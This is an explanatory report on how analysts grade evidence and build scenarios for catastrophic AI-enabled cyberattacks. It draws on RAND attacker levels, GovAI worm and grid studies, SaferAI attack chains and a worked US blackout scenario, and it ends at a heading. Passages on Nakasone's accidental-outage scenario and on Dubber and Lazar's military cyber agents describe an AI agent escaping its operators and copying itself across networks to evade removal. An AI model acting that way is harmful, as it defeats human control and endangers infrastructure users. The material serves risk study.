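# Scenario Planning and Evidence Grading for Catastrophic AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

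## Catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks: the terms and the record

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an AI model does part of the work. The model might find a flaw in software, write code to exploit it, or steer an intrusion from one machine to the next. Most cyberattacks hurt one victim at a time, but a catastrophic one would cut off services that a whole region depends on, or destroy data on so many machines at once that losses run to billions of dollars.

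Attacks of that size are rare, and the two that probably did the most damage, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, came before today's AI models existed. Governments and AI companies therefore have almost no past cases from which to judge the risk. Analysts instead write scenarios, grade the evidence behind each claim and ask experts for estimates.

A common heuristic in national security divides a risk into threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what follows when they do). *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, from the Federation of American Scientists, applies this heuristic to cyberattacks and places AI's main effect under threat, because AI reduces the time, money and expertise an attack takes. The field's basic terms fit into the same three categories.

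### What an attack can hit

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure disrupts society, such as power, water, transport and health care. These systems depend on two kinds of computer technology. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing, patient records and bookings. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, for example by opening a circuit breaker or setting the speed of a pump.

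Breaking machinery through its OT is hard because the attacker has to understand the plant as well as the software. The standard example is Stuxnet, the worm with which the United States and Israel damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The head of the CIA at the time estimated that the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including human intelligence and tests on mock centrifuges, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The malware alone cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. The attack may have delayed Iranian enrichment by several months. A worm that only wipes data costs several orders of magnitude less.

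Even easy attacks on IT systems can stop a physical service. A hospital that loses its patient records may turn ambulances away even if every ventilator works. The phrase "an attack on critical infrastructure" can refer to a locked billing system at a water company or a hijacked controller at its pumping station. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid were of the second kind, which is harder to carry out. Evidence that AI helps attackers lock billing systems is only weak evidence that it helps them hijack pump controllers.

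### Who could carry it out

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale of attackers in a study of how thieves might steal AI models. Each level, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), describes an operation by its people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged. Halstead and Righetti add a rough count of actors by the highest level their operations reach, based on a small survey.

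| Level | Team | Time | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 100–1,000 |
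| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

A level describes an operation rather than the actor behind it. China, for example, can mount an OC5 operation but also runs many low-budget ones. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and its scale combines funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single number. OC3 therefore includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, who don't have a million dollars but already have inside access. The experts RAND consulted agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, so knowledge of the largest operations is the least certain.

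AI makes the scale harder to apply, though the wording partly allows for this by defining levels as operations "comparable to" those of a given number of people with a given budget. If one hacker with a good model can match ten experienced professionals, that hacker is running an OC3 operation on an OC2 budget.

The last column shows why this would matter. Halstead and Righetti ask what would follow if AI enabled a quarter of OC2-level hackers to write what they call elite exploits, meaning code that takes over widely used software remotely, with administrator rights, and without the victim clicking on anything. If only states can write such exploits today, a few dozen actors have the ability. A quarter of the OC2 group is between 2,500 and 25,000. This range doesn't indicate how many of them would want to cause havoc.

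### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from AI over what existing tools give. Marginal risk is the risk with the new AI capability minus the risk without it. An OC5 agency that learns nothing new from a model gets no uplift. Uplift does not always add risk. For example, a model can give uplift to a hobbyist who has no wish to attack anyone, which adds no risk through that hobbyist.

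In an invented example, a $10 billion attack has a 5% chance of happening in a given year without the new model and a 15% chance with it. The expected annual loss rises from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, and the marginal risk is the difference, $1 billion a year. An analyst who reports the whole $1.5 billion as "the risk from AI" wrongly includes the $0.5 billion expected without the model.

Sources differ on what "without it" means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which models need special safeguards, tracks only "net new" harms, meaning those an actor could not cause with existing tools. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. Halstead and Righetti, who ran their survey from mid-2025 to January 2026, use a baseline in which AI stops improving. OpenAI would therefore count any help AI already gave hackers by 2025 as new risk, while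 Halstead and Righetti treat it as part of the baseline.

The baseline for measuring marginal risk can also change. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its own protections stay stronger than the rival's. This reasoning is sound for a single release, and marginal risk is the right measure for judging one model. But it is a poor measure of how safe the world is, because over many releases each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk rises.

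Defenders also have access to the models, which further complicates the calculation. When a software company finds and patches a flaw first, attackers can no longer exploit it. Halstead and Righetti consider the net effect on the balance between attack and defence uncertain and likely to change over time.

### How large is "catastrophic"?

There is no agreed threshold for calling a cyberattack catastrophic. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Halstead and Righetti paraphrase the dollar figure as economic harm, which is looser than the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute. The law covers both tangible and intangible property, but lawyers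 could dispute whether a shipping company's lost week of bookings is property.

The law's cyberattack clause is also narrow, applying only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. People who have a model write a worm and then launch it themselves would seem to fall outside the clause, however large the damage. The law covers expert-level help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it has no matching clause for help with hacking.

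The casualty figure did not come from a fixed principle either. It fell from 100 people in the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft to 50 in its analysis of a later version, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which Halstead and Righetti round to "more than $100 billion". An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same sum to define "catastrophic risk". But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss. The dollar thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

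The higher bar may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework two weeks later, when it placed the model Astra at the top level of cyber capability in *Path to Astra*.

A $10 billion attack is ten times California's dollar threshold but well below OpenAI's. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of a "catastrophic cyberattack" at 10% and another puts it at 0.5%, they may disagree only about what "catastrophic" means.

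### What two worms can and cannot show

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without an attacker breaking into each one. Both made data unusable on a very large number of systems. Halstead and Righetti estimate the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. Published estimates for past worms run from billions to tens of billions of dollars, and Halstead and Righetti judged many of them unreliable. The historical data are thin, and damage is hard to define. Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue, reduced consumption, repair costs and costs to insurers. But a firm may make a lost sale later, or the sale may go to a competitor, in which case the firm loses money but the economy as a whole does not. If an insurer pays for repairs, adding its payout to the repair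 bill counts the same cost twice. When firms don't publish their losses, analysts have to guess them, for instance by scaling up from firms that do. The total excludes harm to health and to international relations.

An error of a factor of two matters when an estimate is close to a threshold. WannaCry's estimated damage is right at $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe, so such an error determines whether the attack qualifies on dollars alone.

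Even if the figures were exact, we could learn little from counting the attacks, because the two are hardly independent observations. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months both worms had used them.

Luck also affected the size of each attack. WannaCry's developers had left an accidental kill switch in the code, which halted the worm after seven hours. NotPetya's developers meant to confine the damage to Ukraine and failed. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two attacks, with modest changes to the code, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

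Extending the record further back adds events that aren't comparable to recent ones. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then put such attacks beyond most individuals, and states carried out the recent major ones. An average over the whole period would combine years when individuals could launch major attacks with years when most could not. AI is a concern because it might bring back conditions like those of the earlier years.

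No worm caused $100 billion in losses in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, and that record puts a rough upper limit on the yearly chance of one. If the chance is a constant *p*, the probability of 26 years without such a worm is (1 − *p*)²⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a yearly chance much above 11%, but it is consistent with anything below that. It cannot distinguish between a yearly chance of 11%, which means expected losses of $11 billion a year, and one of 0.1%, which means $100 million. Even this rough limit assumes that the future resembles the past.

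### From the record to a judgement

Where counting stops, analysts make other kinds of statement, and it helps to keep them apart.

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, without claiming how likely it is. For example, a criminal group uses a freely downloadable AI model to write an exploit for common server software and builds a worm around it. The group loses control of the worm's spread, and ports and hospitals in a dozen countries lose their data in an afternoon. This scenario might deserve a plan whether its probability is 1% or 30%, but the probability can't be determined from the description.

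A forecast is a stated probability or quantity for a defined event by a defined date. "There is a 3% chance that a data-damaging worm causes at least $10 billion of damage in 2026" is a forecast. The 3% is invented, but Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents a question of this form. Someone can check the forecast in January 2027 if people can agree on how much damage there was.

A risk model is a structured account of how a capability leads to harm, how likely that harm is, and how large it would be. The GovAI worm model, for instance, multiplies the chance that attackers can launch a worm by the chance that they are willing to and by the damage the worm would do.

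The numbers in forecasts and risk models are uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness. For an outsider, whether the next worm will contain a mistake like WannaCry's kill switch is a matter of chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, some definite number of criminal groups could write an elite exploit today, but that number isn't in any public source. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, although which kind applies depends on what one knows. For anyone who had read WannaCry's code in time, the kill switch was a known fact rather than a matter of chance.

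A single probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. The probability of rolling a given number on a fair ten-sided die is 10%, and an expert with little to go on might also estimate 10% for some event. One new piece of evidence could move the expert's estimate to 2% or 40%, but it would not change the odds for the die. Halstead and Righetti found substantial disagreement among their respondents over how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-tier attackers are. Both disagreements largely reflect gaps in knowledge, so better evidence could narrow them.

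An analyst assessing a claim about a catastrophic AI-enabled attack therefore has three questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is what could happen, the second is how well the evidence supports each claim in that scenario, and the third is how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do.

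## How attack scenarios are built

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, had no past cases to study either, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. He wrote out imagined crises step by step to find decisions that military planners had not thought through. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack developed the practice for business at Royal Dutch Shell. His team described futures in which oil-producing countries cut supply and prices jumped, so Shell's managers had already thought about an oil shock when the embargo of October 1973 caused one. Wack intended these futures to stop managers from assuming that the oil market would carry on as it was, rather than to serve as forecasts.

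Planners call the method that came out of Shell "intuitive logics", because it relies on the participants' own reasoning about cause and effect rather than on a formal model. Accounts differ on the number of steps, but the order is roughly this:

1. Choose a decision and a date. A water utility might ask whether to keep paying, until 2031, for enough trained staff to run its pumps by hand.
2. List the forces that bear on the decision, such as the skill of attackers, the age of the equipment and relations with hostile states.
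3. Separate the forces whose course is nearly settled from those that could go either way. The pumps will be older in 2031 whatever happens, but nobody knows whether the strongest AI models will be free to download.
4. Rank the open questions by how much they matter to the decision, and make the top two the axes of a two-by-two matrix.
5. Write a story for each of the four boxes, explaining how the world got there from today.
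6. Test the decision against each story.
7. Name early signs that would show which story is coming true.

Suppose the utility builds its scenarios around two uncertainties, whether strong AI models are free to download and whether its suppliers fix software flaws within days or months. These give four possible futures. If manual pumping is worth its cost in three of them, the utility can decide on it without knowing which future it will get.

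Step 4 requires most of the judgement. Two axes leave out every other uncertainty, and if the two tend to move together, some boxes describe unlikely worlds.

For *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, a study for a crisis-management conference in June 2026, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti narrowed 305 research records to 18 studies and drew trends and possible shocks from them. They chose two axes, the sophistication of the AI tool and the skill of the attacker, and wrote three scenarios. In the first, an unskilled criminal rents an AI-driven ransomware service. In the second, a state's hackers combine AI with a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption. In the third, a criminal syndicate releases a fully autonomous attack agent. The second and third scenarios both pair a skilled attacker with a sophisticated tool, and none of the three involves a simple tool. The study therefore has no scenario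 in which a skilled team uses an ordinary chatbot for its routine work.

The most useful part of the study is a table of assumptions. For each scenario, Helgeland and colleagues state who attacks and why, how autonomous the AI is, what condition the defences are in, and whether the events happen in the near or far future. Readers can therefore disagree with one assumption without rejecting the whole scenario.

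The ratings that follow are weaker. Four AI specialists judged the scenarios, and all four rated the rented ransomware "high", which isn't surprising because criminals have rented out ransomware for years. The quantum attack got one "high", one "medium" and two "lows", and the autonomous agent got three "mediums" and a "low". Each specialist used a personal scale, which the researchers converted afterwards, and one specialist claimed only general knowledge of cybersecurity. The researchers defined "high" as a high probability of occurring but declined to give the scenarios probabilities or timelines, and nobody can check such a rating without a date.

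### Combining dimensions

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed a more systematic approach, morphological analysis, in the 1940s. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination, and discards those whose values contradict each other. The remaining combinations are the candidate scenarios, including some that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

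For an AI-enabled attack on a water utility, four dimensions are enough to start with: the type of attack, the AI capability that helps, the actor and the outcome. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers from the US standards agency, notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks and that AI may help with only some of them, which is a reason to keep capability separate from outcome. For example, an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails must still find a way to stop the utility's pumps.

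Each dimension in this invented grid has two values. The AI either writes messages that trick staff or finds flaws in software. Either capability can apply to each of the eight cells below, so the grid covers 16 combinations.

| Attack and outcome | Criminal group that wants a ransom | State preparing for a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Locks office systems; billing stops | Keep | Discard: little military value |
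| Locks office systems; taps run dry | Keep only if the pumps depend on office systems | Keep only if the pumps depend on office systems |
| Disrupts pump controllers; billing stops | Discard: the attack doesn't reach billing | Discard: the attack doesn't reach billing |
| Disrupts pump controllers; taps run dry | Keep | Keep |

Six combinations survive outright, six drop out, and four depend on a fact about the utility that its engineers could look up. Identifying what to ask them is probably the most useful result of the exercise. The grid can't produce scenarios from values nobody listed, so this one leaves out disgruntled employees and accidents.

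Analysts also discard combinations for two different kinds of reason. Some combinations are logically impossible, such as a controller attack that leaves billing untouched but stops billing. Others seem unlikely given the attacker's motives, such as a state attacking a water utility when it would gain little from unpaid bills. The judgement about motives could be wrong, and it will be hard to reopen later if the analyst didn't record which kind of reason removed the combination.

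### Working backward and forward

A grid produces one-line scenarios, but someone still has to work out how each would happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, describes two standard ways safety engineers do this.

Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For a city's taps to run dry for a week, the pumps have to stop, the stored water has to run out, and the staff have to fail to restart the pumps by hand. Stopping the pumps alone would cause only a short disruption. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works backward in this way from $100 billion of damage to the size of blackout that would cause it. This method prevents the analyst from skipping from "the attackers got in" to "the city has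 no water", but the tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of.

Event tree analysis works forward from a first event, such as a stolen password, through each way things could develop. Most branches end harmlessly, perhaps with a password reset. A scenario writer who follows only the branch that ends in disaster leaves out most of the possible outcomes.

Analysts can describe the steps of an attack using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It separates tactics, which are the attacker's aims, from techniques, which are methods of achieving them. The version used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 tactics, including initial access (getting in), lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and impact (doing the damage).

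The SaferAI team considered drawing a full attack tree of the routes into one typical network, but decided against it because one network can't represent a whole class of targets, data on particular set-ups are sparse, and experts would have had to supply an impractical number of estimates. ATT&CK is more abstract, and its 14 tactics suit both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one.

Real attackers skip tactics in the catalogue, repeat them and use them out of order. To simplify, Murray and colleagues generally keep a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. The model leaves out partial success, such as stealing half the files, and steps that help the attacker but aren't essential.

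When a tactic covers several techniques, the scenario also has to specify whether the attacker needs all of them, can try each in turn, or must commit to one. An attacker who can try five techniques has a much better chance than one who must pick a single technique, even if each technique is equally likely to work.

Dividing the chain into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and lets analysts match it to tests of specific AI skills. But every subdivision commits the scenario to particular routes, and real attackers may take others. An expert estimating whether a state could get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states succeed, but that knowledge is less useful for estimating whether the state could get in by one particular method. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for different steps, and their combined answers then describe an attack that none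 of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues keep the steps broad for the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

The SaferAI team first had to choose which attacks to build chains for. It used three dimensions: actor, target and "vector", meaning the type of attack. The actors came from RAND's OC1 to OC5 scale, the targets from American and British lists of infrastructure sectors, and the vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations, which equals five actor levels times 16 American sectors times seven attack types.

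The team then merged the sectors into four groups of targets. It also rewrote the list of vectors with help from cybersecurity experts, because an item like "phishing" (tricking people with fake messages) is only one step of an attack. To narrow the options, the team favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where it expected AI to help noticeably, and dropped near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped refine the list over several rounds.

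| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Deceptive business emails |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to gain access for sale |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware with a threat to publish data |
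| OC3 | Large company | Ransomware with a threat to publish data |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office systems to control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office systems to control systems |
| OC5 | Defence, government or communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

The team included small and large versions of the same attack so they could compare them and examine whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended victims.

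The list of nine scenarios has gaps for readers interested in catastrophes. Only two involve sabotage of a physical service, and none describes a data-damaging worm like NotPetya. One of the four target groups, transport and emergency services, has no scenario. The preference for common attacks suits a list meant to cover most everyday harm, but it tends to exclude catastrophes, which are rare by definition. Measuring all harm in dollars also makes it hard to represent an attack that mainly causes deaths.

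Removing "unrealistic" combinations can also exclude scenarios that a study of AI uplift should test. Murray and colleagues give the example of hobbyists, who generally can't attack critical infrastructure. That is true of hobbyists without AI, but whether AI changes it is one of the main things such a study should find out. A study using this list could find that AI helps an OC4 state attack a larger power plant, but not that it helps an OC2 hacker attack any power plant, because the list has no such scenario.

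The requirement that AI should help has a similar effect. The team selected scenarios in which it expected uplift, rather than a random sample, so the finding that current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine doesn't show that AI raises the risk of most cyberattacks.

Halstead and Righetti instead studied one scenario in depth. They chose data-damaging worms partly for their track record and possible scale, and partly because such worms depend on one fairly narrow technical skill and would appeal to many actors if that skill became easy to acquire. Developers can test a model for this skill, which makes the scenario convenient to analyze. But if analysts prefer scenarios with a single testable bottleneck, they will tend to neglect attacks that require many moderate skills and a lot of coordination.

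### Interviews, vignettes and arguments

Most published scenarios are built without a grid or a tree. Axios' *The Big One* draws on the experience of seven former senior officials and security experts, whom reporters asked what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Some gave reasons for their answers. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects an attack on a few targets or one industry, because an attacker has no reason to use its best weapons on everything at once. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested that a state already inside American food or water systems might lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage by accident. The experts tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because states know that the United States could respond to a deliberate attack with more than cyber weapons.

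SaferAI's dimensions could not generate Nakasone's scenario, because the actor in it doesn't intend the harm. The scenario's first step is well supported, since hackers linked to the Chinese government are known to have had access to American infrastructure. The next step, in which an agent escapes its operators and accidentally causes an outage, has no support beyond his judgement. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. He gave no size or deadline for the attack, so his prediction could never be proved wrong.

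*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a scenario set in 2030. The power is out, banks and phones have failed, flights are grounded, and hospital ventilators will soon stop. No one knows who attacked or why. The essay's main evidence that this could happen is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in simulated hacking contests. A high score in these contests is evidence that a model can break into software, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could make power, banking, telephones and aviation fail together and keep them down.

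The recommendations depend less on the vignette than the essay's opening suggests. One is to settle who is in charge during a cyber emergency, because the agency that coordinates the national response lacks clear authority to direct other parts of government. That gap would matter in a much smaller attack too. The vignette can prompt thinking about the response without a named attacker, but it needs one to serve as evidence that the attack is plausible.

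Dubber and Lazar (2025) build their scenario by argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. In it, a state develops a fully autonomous cyber weapon and then loses control of it. They cite AI tools that already help at each of the seven attack stages in Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. One example is state hackers' use of language models to translate documents and process stolen mailboxes. The study by Helgeland and colleagues does not cover this combination of a skilled attacker and a simple tool.

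They say a state might build such a weapon to coerce an enemy by threatening its infrastructure. A small state might also want a system that retaliates automatically after its leaders are dead or cut off. The danger becomes catastrophic, they argue, if the agent copies itself across many networks, because defenders could never be sure they had removed every copy.

Dubber and Lazar know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent, and they concede that the final stage, deciding what to do inside the target and doing it, is the least developed. They describe the remaining work as mostly integration, which may understate the difficulty. If each of seven stages works 90% of the time, independently and without retries, the whole chain works 48% of the time (0.9⁷). At 70% per stage, it works 8% of the time. An attack can therefore usually fail even when tools help at every stage,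 although an agent that can retry a failed stage does better than these figures.

Dubber and Lazar also answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile. They reply that network traffic follows well-defined rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage with no ability to adapt. But those worms were robust partly because they were simple, so their success is weak evidence that a large system with many parts would be reliable. The second objection is that defenders would notice such large models copying themselves. They reply that several past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes went undetected at the time. This is a better answer, though moving stolen data out of a network is easier than secretly running a large model inside one. The third objection is that states could ban these weapons. Their reply, the strongest of the three, is that inspectors can't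 easily verify a ban on code, and that code spreads more easily than uranium. The paper gives no probabilities, so even a reader who accepts every step can't tell whether to worry more about this scenario than about ransomware.

### Tests of plausibility

Four working tests help separate scenarios worth analysing from those that are merely frightening. The scenario should name an actor and a motive. Each step should have a precedent or rest on an openly stated assumption. The defenders should respond competently. The writer should name at least one point where the attack would fail. The tests give uneven results when applied to one scenario from each source.

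| Scenario | Actor and motive | Support for the steps | Defenders | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental outage (Axios) | A state that wants access, not an outage | Precedent for the access; none for the loss of control | Threat of retaliation deters a deliberate attack | Not stated |
| 2030 collapse (CSIS) | None | One test score | Respond only after the collapse | Not stated |
| Rented ransomware (Helgeland and colleagues) | Unskilled criminal, for money | Existing crimes, plus listed assumptions | Short of staff; try to recover data | Not stated |
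| Runaway military agent (Dubber and Lazar) | A state that wants to coerce or deter | A tool cited for each stage | Fail to notice or remove every copy | A reliable planning system may not be achievable yet |
| Infrastructure sabotage (Murray and colleagues) | OC4 state; motive inferred from the type of attack | ATT&CK tactics, reviewed by an expert | Strength of defence follows from the target | Every essential tactic |

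The actor test is hard to apply. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to simulate a real attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model. When describing a motive, scenario writers should therefore explain why the actor would choose this attack over an easier one that achieves the same end. For example, a gang that wants money has little reason to sabotage a turbine if it can lock the billing system and demand a ransom.

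Each step in an attack scenario must have either a precedent or a stated assumption. Requiring a precedent for the attack as a whole would rule out anything new, including the first catastrophe of its kind. But if every step is an assumption, an analyst has no evidence to examine.

Scenario writers most often neglect the defenders. Real operators respond to an attack by disconnecting networks, calling in help and switching to manual control, but it is easy to write a story in which only the attackers adapt.

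The water utility's scenario can pass all four tests in a few sentences. A state that expects a conflict within a year wants to distract its opponent's government. It enters the utility's office network by deceiving an employee, as many attackers have done. It then uses AI to understand the control system and stops the pumps. The scenario is built on the assumption that AI can do this much faster than the state's own engineers could. The utility disconnects the control system within hours and sends its staff to run the pumps by hand. If enough of them still know how, the water supply continues and the scenario fails.

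## A $100 billion attack on the US power grid as a worked scenario

The water utility's staff can run its pumps by hand only while the pumps have electricity. A long blackout would also shut down phones, fuel stations, banks and eventually hospitals, so analysts of catastrophic attacks often choose the power grid as the target in their scenarios. In July 2026, GovAI published Matthew van der Merwe's study of a $100 billion grid attack. He worked backward from the damage to the blackout, and then to the capabilities the attackers would need.

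The $100 billion is therefore an assumption rather than a finding, which readers can easily miss. In the newsletter post *Time To Get Prepared?*, Snyder wrote that GovAI had "forecast" what would happen and presented the blackout as a reason for alarm. But the size of the blackout follows from the $100 billion van der Merwe started with, and is not evidence of how likely the attack is.

### From dollars to a blackout

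GovAI estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 700 million person-days without power, or about $143 of damage per person per day.

The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, or roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout costs a bit under 60% of what the people affected would normally produce. This seems reasonable. Some work continues on backup generators and firms make up some of the rest later, which reduces the loss, but spoiled food, broken equipment and lost business elsewhere add to it.

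The North American blackout of August 2003 provides another check. It began with overloaded lines and a failed alarm system in Ohio, with no attacker involved. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them for two days or less. Official estimates put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, or $100 to $250 for each of the roughly 40 million Americans who lost power. Prices have risen since then, but $143 per day is still roughly consistent with those figures.

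It is only an average, though, and the second week of a blackout could cost more than the first as backup generators run out of fuel. Other combinations give 700 million person-days, such as 50 million people for two weeks.

### How far this is from past attacks

GovAI describes such a blackout as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The usual comparison is the blackout that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the first known to result from a cyberattack. According to Verdict, a worker at a regional electricity company watched his cursor move by itself and open one circuit breaker after another, and more than 230,000 people lost power. The outage lasted several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

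If all 230,000 people affected lost power for six hours, the attack caused about 1.4 million person-hours of disruption. GovAI's scenario involves 16.8 billion, about 12,000 times as many. However, American investigators reported 225,000 customers rather than people, and a customer is often a household. At 2.5 people per customer, the factor drops to about 5,000. If 230,000 people lost power for an average of three hours, it rises to about 24,000. "Four orders of magnitude" is a fair summary of that range.

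A second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), a threat model posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that the attackers also tried to disable safety equipment so that restoring power would be dangerous. This failed because of errors in their code, and crews restored power by hand.

The Caracas blackout of 3 January 2026 could change the comparison. It happened as American forces seized Venezuela's president, and Georgia Tech attributes it to a cyber operation rather than to bombs or cut lines. If all of the city's roughly three million people lost power for a full day, which is an upper limit, the gap would shrink from 12,000 to about 230. GovAI's claim therefore holds only if the outage was much smaller, or if an operation alongside a military raid doesn't count as a grid cyberattack.

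Other attacks have affected energy sites without causing a blackout. One damaged control equipment in Poland in December 2025, according to the blog post *AI Vs Nation*. An opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in July 2026, with little damage because the plant was minor. A grid can usually replace the output of one lost plant, so stopping a plant is much easier than causing a blackout. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid. That month, McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reported a senior energy official's warning that the grid's expansion was giving attackers more targets.

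### Two ways to cause a week-long blackout

Grid operators have to match the supply of electricity to demand from moment to moment. GovAI analyses two ways an attacker might defeat them.

One way to attack the grid is to physically damage critical equipment. Large transformers and generators are often built for a particular site and take months to replace. But operators keep generating capacity in reserve and routinely deal with broken machines, so the attacker would have to damage many at once, preferably when demand is high and reserves are low.

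The other is a cascading blackout. If a grid suddenly loses a large amount of supply, automatic protection disconnects equipment to keep it from burning out. This can overload the equipment still running, which then disconnects too, and the failure spreads. But the same protection leaves most machinery intact, and Tomes notes that operators can usually restore power within 24 hours. An attacker who wants a week-long blackout must therefore trigger the cascade and then keep operators from restoring power.

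According to GovAI, the main constraint on either route is the operational capacity to coordinate many kinds of skill in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single narrow technical bottleneck. A worm can reach all its victims with one elite exploit, but power stations and substations have different equipment, layouts and networks, so a method that works at one site may fail at the next. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly expected grid attacks in general to require months of planning, large resources and a team with a broad range of expertise.

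A model's success on an exploit-writing test is weaker evidence about a $100 billion grid attack than about worms, because the grid attacker would still need to understand the equipment, stay hidden at many sites and act at all of them at once.

The number of targets is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations also cites a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages. Starting a blackout may take far fewer targets than sustaining one, which could explain part of the difference between nine and hundreds. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University say that studies often produce conflicting results because many use artificial or outdated maps of the grid and simulate its reserves and emergency procedures differently. They add that most analyses assume normal operation, although weaknesses often appear when the grid is already under stress.

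### Why Lloyd's reached a higher figure

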